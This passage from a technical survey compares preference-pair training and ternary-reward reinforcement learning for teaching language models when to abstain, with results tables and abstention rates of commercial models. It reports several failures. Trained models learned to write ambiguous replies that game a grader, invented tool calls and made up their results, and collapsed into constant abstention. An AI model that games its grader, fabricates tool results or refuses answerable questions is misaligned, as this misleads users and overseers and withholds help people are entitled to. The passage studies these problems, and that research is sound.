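Abstention improved as the share of training pairs from the fourth case rose from 10% to about 70%, then got worse as the model began to decline to answer too often. Throughout, a higher share made the model worse at using good passages and at ignoring bad ones. Only about a third of the test questions belonged to the fourth case, so a 70% share in training is about twice the share in the test.

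How well the training carries over to other questions is less certain. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the starting model got 27% right and 73% wrong. The version trained on the three original datasets got about 18% right and 25% wrong, and abstained on 56%. Random abstention would have left about 12% right, so the trained model did better, but by a smaller margin than in the main test. A version trained on HotpotQA itself got 31% right and 32% wrong, and abstained on 37%.

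The best result came from a test with deliberately falsified passages, where wrong answers fell from about 57% to 13% and correct ones rose slightly. The researchers take this as evidence that the model resists attacks that plant false documents. However, the model had trained on 4,500 examples from the same dataset, so it may have learned to recognise that dataset's style of falsification, and an attacker could write false passages differently.

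### Abstaining whenever the documents lack the answer

Some systems should answer only from their documents, even if the model knows more, because their readers need to check the sources. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs for this purpose in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. In their method, Trust-Align, the chosen reply states the reference claims that the documents support and cites a document for each. If the documents support none of them, the chosen reply is an apology for not finding an answer.

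The rejected replies contain one or more of five errors:

- leaving out or misstating claims the documents support
- answering when the documents don't contain the answer
- declining when they do
- citing more documents than necessary
- citing documents that don't support the statement

To collect the preference pairs, the researchers combined about 10,000 questions with different sets of relevant and irrelevant documents, producing about 70,000 inputs. For the unanswerable inputs, they chose documents that resembled the relevant ones but lacked the answer. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B made errors on about 41,000 inputs, and the researchers kept roughly the worst half of these, which gave them 19,000 pairs.

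Nine models from three families, trained on these pairs, beat the comparison methods in 26 of 27 combinations of model and test on a score that averages answer correctness, abstention and citation quality. The labels are equally valid for every model because they depend only on the documents. In the closed-book setting, labels borrowed from another model made models abstain on the wrong questions.

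That average doesn't show how well the models chose when to abstain. With two worked examples in the prompt but no training, Llama 3 8B answered at most 4% of the questions on each of the three tests. After training with FRONT, which teaches citation but not abstention, it answered at least 99%. Trust-Align brought the share it answered much closer to the share that could be answered. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the model answered 56%, and 64% were answerable.

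A model can make many wrong decisions even when its overall share is realistic. The published scores imply the following rates for Llama 3 8B after SFT alone and after Trust-Align's DPO. QAMPARI answers are lists, and ELI5 answers are explanations.

| Test | Training | Answered, of answerable questions | Declined, of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | SFT | 80% | 51% |
| ASQA | DPO | 68% | 65% |
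| QAMPARI | SFT | 53% | 88% |
| QAMPARI | DPO | 50% | 89% |
| ELI5 | SFT | 49% | 83% |
| ELI5 | DPO | 35% | 90% |

On ELI5, 207 of the 1,000 questions were answerable. The DPO model answered 155 questions, but only 73 of those were answerable. DPO did little to help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The two rates for each test add up to about the same total for SFT and DPO on ASQA and QAMPARI, and to a lower total for DPO on ELI5. DPO mainly made this model abstain more often and cite sources better. Its citation score on QAMPARI, for example, rose from 48.0 to 58.8.

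Llama 3 8B still needed unanswerable questions in its training data to learn to refuse. When Song, Sim and colleagues removed them, it answered every question on ASQA.

Trust-Align treats any answer the documents don't support as an error, even if it is correct and the model knows it well. This goes further than *Divide-Then-Align*, which still ranks such an answer above "I don't know" if the model knows it. By that standard, Trust-Align would have Llama 2 13B decline about 18% of TriviaQA questions that it could answer from memory. Song, Sim and colleagues accept that many applications should let the model use its own knowledge, but chose to study systems that must rely on the documents.

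### When abstentions are much shorter than answers

In legal research, an answer needs a source. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* starts with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a supporting passage from a guide for judges. To make a question unanswerable, the researchers remove that passage and every other passage on the same topic, which they identify by section number. They fill the context with ten other passages, chosen at random, by keyword search or by similarity of meaning.

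Four open models, with 14 to 744 billion parameters, correctly declined to answer 95% of the time when the replacement passages were random. This fell to about 74% when the passages were chosen by keyword search or similarity of meaning, because they looked relevant. Testing with random passages alone would therefore make abstention look easier than it is in a real search system.

The researchers paired up the four models' replies to each question. If the supporting passage was present, they compared two replies in this order, stopping at the first difference:

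1. An attempted answer beats an abstention.
2. An answer that the passages fully support beats one that they support less well.
3. A correct answer beats an incorrect one.
4. A complete answer beats an incomplete one.

When the supporting passage was missing, replies were judged only on whether they abstained, so an abstention ranked above any answer, even a correct one. This produced 1,220 preference pairs.

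The first rule reverses part of the usual ranking, because even a wrong answer ranks above "I don't know" when the supporting passage is present. In the main dataset, roughly a fifth of the attempted answers to answerable questions were incorrect, incomplete or not fully supported. Half of all the pairs ranked an attempted answer above an abstention, so some of them probably trained the model to prefer a flawed answer. Checking correctness before comparing an answer with an abstention would avoid this.

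The researchers focused on a different problem, the length of the replies. Answers averaged 94 tokens (words or parts of words) and abstentions 11 in pairs where the answer ranked higher, compared with 104 and 12 in pairs where the abstention did. A model's total log-probability for a reply is a sum over its tokens, so short replies tend to score higher regardless of content. Training could also have taught the model a general preference for long replies, since a long answer ranked above a short abstention in 451 training pairs and below it in only 264.

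Ministral-8B rewrote the short replies to balance the lengths. The table shows how often two models then assigned the higher average log-probability per token to the better reply in a legal pair. The general pairs come from ContextualJudgeBench, a dataset for judging replies against supplied passages.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2 2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General | 66.4% | 67.6% |
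| Legal, original lengths | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Legal, balanced lengths | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General and balanced legal | 81.4% | 84.9% |

With balancing, the legal pairs improved Ministral-8B by 22.5 points instead of 2.6, but the rewriting changed more than length. For unanswerable questions, it expanded a one-line abstention to two or three sentences, as intended. For answerable questions, it replaced the rejected abstention with an invented answer of similar length, so those pairs trained the model to prefer a real answer to a made-up one instead of training it not to abstain unnecessarily.

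The researchers rewrote the test pairs in the same way, using the same model, so a model trained on balanced pairs could have learned to recognise the style of the rewritten replies. The rise from 56% to 92% after DPO, reported earlier, has the same problem because it used these rewritten pairs. A fairer test of length balancing would still compare an answer with an abstention, but lengthen only the abstention.

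The results on ContextualJudgeBench itself are better evidence, because its pairs were not part of the rewriting. After training on the general and balanced legal pairs, Ministral-8B preferred an abstention in 78% of the cases where the passages lacked the answer, up from 30%, and an answer in 93% of the cases where they contained it, up from 74%. Both rates rose, so the model hadn't simply become more cautious, though each figure comes from 50 pairs or fewer.

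The training also carried over to American law, but unevenly. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing law, Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it preferred "Yes" almost every time. Afterwards, it was right on 61% of the "Yes" questions and 74% of the "No" questions. On 117 bar exam questions, its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, which could be chance. Two Qwen models gained less than three points on either test. Both tests compare a correct answer with a wrong one, so they don't show whether abstention carried over. The researchers also didn't test whether the trained models write better answers, only which of two replies they prefer.

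### Admitting that a tool is missing

A model that can call tools, such as a weather service or a booking system, may also get a request that needs a tool it doesn't have. In the preferred response, the model reports that the tool is missing, and in the rejected one it invents a tool and makes up the result. These pairs are easier to label than closed-book ones because the prompt lists the available tools, so nobody has to estimate which questions the model can answer from memory.

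In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of preference pairs. When the necessary tool was missing, they ranked admitting this above inventing a call and its result. When the tool was available, they ranked calling it correctly above declining to help. The second kind has the same purpose as closed-book pairs that rank a correct answer above "I don't know".

The test uses 296 tools and requests that can't be fulfilled without the right one. In one version the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was tested before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to reason and call tools. The last column shows its average reward on ordinary tool tasks.

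| Model | Invented or misused a tool, none available | Invented or misused a tool, irrelevant one available | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

(The first two columns also count replies that made up an answer without mentioning a tool.)

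Reinforcement learning doubled the task reward but made the model invent tools far more often. Warning the model not to use any tool it hadn't been given barely helped. DPO reversed over 60% of the increase in invented tool calls but also lost almost half of the gain in task reward. The model still invented tools more often than the original model did.

One DPO experiment can't establish Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing invented calls unavoidably makes the model less useful. A different mix of the two kinds of pair might have preserved more of the reward, since changing the mix in *Divide-Then-Align* changed the balance between answering and abstaining. The reward also doesn't show whether the model declined to use tools it had or used them less well. Only declining to use them would be over-abstention, which more pairs that prefer a correct call might fix.

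The test with an irrelevant tool may also exaggerate the problem. Its prompt told the model that it needed to call functions to get information or perform actions, which encouraged a call even when none could help. Larger models did much better, although reasoning still made them worse. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, invented or misused a tool 1.0% of the time when it had no tools and 15.5% of the time when it had an irrelevant one. The rates for its reasoning version were 4.4% and 21.3%.

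## Is a direct score for right, wrong and abstaining better than preference pairs?

Researchers usually build preference pairs before training begins. If a program can check answers while the model trains, they can skip the pairs and give each reply a score of +1 if it is correct, 0 if it abstains and −1 if it is wrong. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. This scoring scheme is called a ternary reward. Preference pairs worked better in an early comparison from 2024, but the ternary reward has worked better in most later ones.

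### How a group of replies replaces the pairs

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in 2024 by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model answers each question several times, often eight, and a grader scores every reply. GRPO then calculates an "advantage" for each one:

advantage = (score of the reply − average score in the group) / standard deviation of the scores

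Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table gives the advantages for four small groups.

| Replies in the group | Correct answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" three times, "I don't know" once | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |
| "I don't know" once, three wrong birthdays | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| "1869" twice, "1859" once, "I don't know" once | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
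| "1869" once, "1859" twice, "I don't know" once | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

The Canberra group has the same effect as a pair that ranks "Canberra" above "I don't know", and the birthday group has the same effect as a pair that ranks "I don't know" above "3 July". The two Suez Canal groups cover the whole ranking, which neither of the 2024 methods for building pairs does for a single question.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score. The result equals the average difference between that reply's score and the score of every reply in the group, so GRPO compares all possible pairs within the group. A correct answer outscores a wrong one by twice as much as it outscores an abstention.

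In the last two rows, "I don't know" becomes less likely when right answers outnumber wrong ones and more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This matches the break-even point of 0.5 that the earlier formula gives for these scores. The last row is an exception to Wei and colleagues' statement that any group with an abstention and a correct answer discourages abstaining.

The table also shows why right-or-wrong rewards eliminate abstention. If "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, training on the Canberra group still makes that reply less likely. But every reply in the birthday group then has the same score and an advantage of zero, so nothing makes "I don't know" more likely again.

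GRPO always compares the model's current replies. If training raises the model's recall of the canal date from six correct replies in ten to nine, later groups will reflect the improvement, but a label from before training would not. However, GRPO can only learn from replies the model produces. If none of the replies in a group abstain, the group gives no direct signal about when to abstain.

### Three comparisons

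Xu and colleagues included a direct score as a baseline in their 2024 paper. They trained Llama 2 with PPO, using either their reward model or simple rules that gave +1, 0 or −1. Wei and colleagues later compared GRPO and the ternary reward with a rerun of Xu and colleagues' method, RLKF. Gao, Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison in *KARL* (2026), but their version of RLKF used DPO instead of a reward model.

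The table gives the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order. None of these tests used retrieved documents.

| Test | Method using pairs | Direct score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Llama 2 7B (Xu and colleagues) | 31.9 / 11.9 / 56.2 | 27.6 / 32.4 / 40.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B (Xu and colleagues) | 17.0 / 40.4 / 42.6 | 8.6 / 40.4 / 51.0 |
| Average of four benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B (Wei and colleagues) | 24.9 / 34.7 / 40.4 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
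| Average of four benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B (Wei and colleagues) | 16.5 / 39.1 / 44.4 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B (Gao and colleagues) | 28.7 / 40.6 / 30.7 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 7B (Gao and colleagues) | 24.9 / 31.9 / 43.2 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |

In Xu and colleagues' tests, preference pairs gave more correct answers than the direct score and no more wrong ones. In the next three rows, the direct score gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. In the last row, the direct score halved the correct answers but removed more than four fifths of the wrong ones, so it is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.5.

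For Llama 3.1 8B, Wei and colleagues' ternary reward also did much better than random abstention. It left 31% correct, while withholding the untrained model's answers at random, to the same coverage on each benchmark, would have left about 21%.

### Why do the results conflict?

Both versions in the 2024 experiment used PPO, so the algorithm alone can't explain why the direct score did worse. But PPO may have needed the reward model more than GRPO would. PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well the model will do on each question, then compares each reply's score with that prediction. For the model to learn when to abstain, the critic has to learn which questions are hard. GRPO estimates difficulty roughly from the scores of other replies to the same question.

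Xu and colleagues' reward model had already learned something about difficulty from 10,000 arithmetic questions, while the PPO stage used only 3,000. This is consistent with the rule-based version abstaining often but on the wrong questions. It was right on 46% of the arithmetic questions it attempted, compared with 73% for RLKF.

The starting models also differed. Before training, Llama 2 abstained on under 5% of arithmetic questions with no system prompt and on about 45% with its cautious default prompt. Llama 3.1 abstained on about 15% of the questions in Wei and colleagues' tests. But a lack of abstentions is unlikely to explain the 2024 result, because the rule-based version still abstained on 40% of the arithmetic questions after training.

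The grader is a less likely cause on arithmetic, where a program can easily compare two numbers, but it matters much more for trivia. When Wei and colleagues replaced their grader, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with simple rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. The rules probably marked many correct answers as wrong, which made abstaining look like the best choice.

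The GSM8K result is the weakest evidence against direct scoring, because only RLKF's training included GSM8K problems.

The later comparisons have a different weakness, which is that the ternary reward uses an answer key throughout training. It can therefore teach a model to answer better as well as when to abstain. On CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two things, Wei and colleagues' method raised correct answers from about 50% to 69%, but abstentions only from 11% to 15%. In the analysis described earlier, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also attributed the method's advantage over untrained models to better answers. Better answers may explain some of its lead over RLKF too.

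### Does it help to refresh the pairs?

Wei and colleagues also tested DPO directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a fixed set of pairs, then ran four more rounds, building new pairs from the latest version of the model each time (iterative DPO). The results are averages over the same four benchmarks, this time with retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
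| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| GRPO with the ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Refreshing the pairs helped a lot. After three rounds, the model gave as many correct answers as the one trained with GRPO, but its rate of wrong answers was 13 points higher. The fourth round undid much of the progress, so a developer using this method would need a separate set of questions to decide when to stop.

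However, this was a poor test of what preference pairs can do. As in Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning, a question counted as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, so a question the model gets right 1% of the time had a 92% chance of counting as known. Known questions produced pairs that ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, so the model wasn't trained to abstain on most hard questions. The method also had no pairs that ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" and no initial round of SFT on abstentions. Cheng and colleagues' recipe has both, but none of these papers compares it with GRPO.

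Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap in *TIAR*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. Averaged over the six datasets they chose as representative, Llama 3.1's F1 score for abstention was 76.4 after DPO and 77.8 after GRPO with the ternary reward. Qwen3's scores were 85.3 and 86.0. Their DPO pairs also taught abstention only on questions the model never got right. As noted earlier, though, AbstentionBench reveals little about whether a model knows which facts it lacks.

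### Why fixed labels didn't help

Wei and colleagues also added their knowledge labels to the ternary reward. On questions labelled unknown, an abstention earned +1 and any other reply −1. With retrieved documents, this lowered correct answers from 44.4% to 42.1% and left wrong answers at about 19%. They attribute the result to the labels staying fixed as the model learns.

The advantage formula suggests a more specific reason. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, raising the score for abstaining from 0 to +1 doubles both the gap between their scores and the standard deviation, so every advantage stays the same. The labels therefore matter only when the model correctly answers a question labelled unknown, and then they penalise that answer.

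So this experiment shows that stale labels can do harm in GRPO, but it can't show whether good labels help in DPO, which has no such scaling. Adding the labels to the right-or-wrong reward, which otherwise scores abstentions the same as wrong answers, did raise abstention from almost zero to about 12% and lower wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3%.

### Choosing the reward for an abstention

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three different scores for an abstention and tested it on CRAG with retrieved documents:

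| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is best, but they judge the runs by correct answers minus wrong ones, which favours that setting. Moving from −0.5 to 0 lost one correct answer for every seven wrong ones it removed, which is worthwhile for almost any penalty on wrong answers. Moving from 0 to +0.5 reduced correct answers by six points and wrong ones by under four, which is worthwhile only if the penalty is above about 1.7, as it might well be for a medical system.

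Smaller models can be much more sensitive to this setting. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table gives the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
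|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The break-even points explain much of this pattern. At −0.5, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 25%, the chance a blind guess has among four options. Neither model abstained at that setting.

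Granite was right on about 47% of the questions before training. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it should switch from always answering to always abstaining once the break-even point passes its overall accuracy. Granite's abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% between break-even points of 0.375 and 0.5. Always abstaining at +0.3 may have been a sensible response to the reward, since Granite could tell so little about which of its answers were right.

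Qwen, which was right about two thirds of the time before training, changed more gradually. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Granite almost never abstained on open-ended maths problems to begin with, so the reward couldn't teach it to. With a reward of −0.25, reinforcement learning raised its correct answers from 46% to 66%, but it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues then added a round of SFT in which a random 30% of the targets were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Direct scoring can therefore also need the preliminary SFT that preference pairs need.

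### Collapse into constant abstention

A model can also learn to abstain even when it could score higher by answering. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with the ternary reward, abstentions rose quickly and correct answers fell. In the run with the smallest batches (64 questions), the model soon abstained on everything. Every reply then had the same score, so all advantages were zero and learning stopped.

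They trace the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Among the groups that affect abstention, these were the most common early in training, and all of them make "I don't know" more likely. The phrase is the same for every question, so making it more likely on hard questions probably makes it more likely on easy ones too. Correct answers differ from question to question and don't reinforce each other in the same way.

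Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't weaken the effect of these groups. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of 2.65 whether it scores 0 or −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. A lower reward only helps in groups that also contain a correct answer.

KARL changes the reward and trains in two stages. If any of the eight replies to a question is correct, KARL treats the question as solvable and scores abstentions −1, the same as wrong answers. If none is correct, abstentions score +1. In the first stage, half of the questions use this reward and the other half use a right-or-wrong reward, which encourages the model to try to answer. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

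The results on Natural Questions show which part mattered:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| New reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward only, then the new reward | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |

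The new reward alone did little better than the ternary one. Most of the gain in correct answers came from a first training stage in which the model practised answering. But when that whole stage used the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

The new reward also sets a low standard for answering. It counts a question as solvable if the model gets it right at least once in eight tries, so a question the model gets right one time in twelve has an even chance of qualifying. Cheng and colleagues' default rule requires ten correct answers out of ten.

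Whether KARL improves on the ternary reward therefore depends on how harmful wrong answers are. It raised Llama's correct answers by 7.8 points and its wrong answers by 5.2 points, which is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a correct one. With Qwen2.5 7B, correct answers rose by 14.4 points and wrong answers by 19.1 points, which is better only if the penalty is less than about 0.75 times the reward. Gao and colleagues report that KARL beats the ternary reward on both models by Xu and colleagues' reliability score, but the ternary reward does better with Qwen if the score is correct answers minus wrong ones.

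The choice of training questions matters too. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it barely learned to abstain and got 51% of the test questions wrong. Training on questions it got right about 10% of the time worked nearly as well as the standard mix.

### Reweighting abstentions by the group's success rate

Pan and colleagues leave the ternary reward as it is and adjust each abstention's advantage afterwards. They add 1 − 2p to it, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. This raises the advantage from 1.73 to 2.73 in the birthday group, where every attempt was wrong, and lowers it from −1.73 to −2.73 in the Canberra group, where every attempt was right.

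The change comes after the advantages are calculated because a higher reward for abstaining would also raise the group average, which would reduce the advantage of the rare correct answers to hard questions. Changing the reward itself gave an accuracy of 66.3%, compared with 67.1% for the ordinary ternary reward.

Both the ternary reward and the added term switch from encouraging abstention to discouraging it when half of the attempts are correct, so the adjustment only strengthens the existing signal and doesn't move the break-even point. It also increases the influence of groups with no correct answers, which Gao and colleagues say cause the abstention trap.

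Any benefit of TIAR over the ternary reward appears to be small. TIAR had a higher F1 score on 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was 72.6% for TIAR and 72.7% for the ternary reward. On the six representative datasets, TIAR's average F1 was 0.4 points higher with Llama and 0.7 lower with Qwen. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the main results for Llama, it has the best F1 without a tie in only one. Each result comes from a single training run.

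### When are pairs still the better choice?

Direct scoring needs a grader during training, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that when a single language model judged whether each reply was correct, wrong or an abstention, the trained model began to write ambiguous replies that could pass as correct if they happened to include the answer and as uncertain if they didn't. To prevent this, they first searched each reply for phrases such as "I don't know", counted any match as an abstention, and sent only the remaining replies to the grader.

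People can check preference pairs before training starts, which is useful when grading is slow or requires experts, as in law. Pairs can also include judgements that are hard to turn into a fixed score, such as which of two answers cites its sources better. A reward model trained on pairs can score replies to questions that have no answer key.

Preference pairs can include an "I don't know" written in advance, even if the model never abstains. GRPO can't reward abstaining until the model produces an "I don't know" itself, which SFT can teach it to do beforehand.

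DPO takes less computing power during training because it doesn't generate new replies. Pan and colleagues' GRPO runs took about 107 GPU-hours per model on only 656 questions. The difference in grading is smaller than it might seem, because building preference pairs also requires graded replies. Gao and colleagues graded eight replies to each of 19,200 questions, and Cheng and colleagues' recipe needs at least ten graded samples per question just for the labels. Pairs can be reused to test different training settings, but only for the model whose answers they describe.

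The later comparisons favour direct scoring when the grader is reliable, there is enough computing power and the model already abstains sometimes. The size of the gain for a strong model is less clear. On CRAG with retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues' method raised the correct-minus-wrong score by 32 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 8.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, which started from a much higher score.

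### What have the leading laboratories disclosed?

In published tests, commercial models differ widely in how often they abstain. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, asked 25 models for short descriptions of randomly chosen people, places and things, including three specific facts about each. They first checked whether the model had abstained or described something else. The table converts their results for seven models into shares of all replies. A reply in the first column can still contain wrong details.

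| Model | Described the right subject | Described something else | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 11% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 4% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 57% | 7% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 7% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok 4 | 81% | 9% | 9% |

These models all date from 2025 and have since been replaced. Pan and colleagues tested slightly newer models on questions that models should decline to answer because their information might be out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 73% of them, GPT-5.2 on 36% and Gemini 3 on 20%.

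Public information on more recent models is patchier. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without documents or tools. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If the net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, slightly under half of the net increase in answers was correct.

Anthropic used that measure for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report, the model got 60.1% of a set of hard questions right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

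Knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model better at abstaining. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but only 15th on the part that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

Abstention rates also depend on the settings and the test. More reasoning effort often turned Claude Opus 4.6's "I don't know" into a wrong answer, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. GPT-6-Astra abstained on 96% of the finance questions in *FinCutBench*, but it may abstain much less often on everyday questions.

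None of these figures shows whether a company gave a reward for abstaining during training, or how large it was. Anthropic evaluated a model using correct minus wrong, but it may not have trained the model with that score. OpenAI's guidelines contain the usual ranking but not the method used to teach it, which could be preference pairs, a ternary reward or something else.
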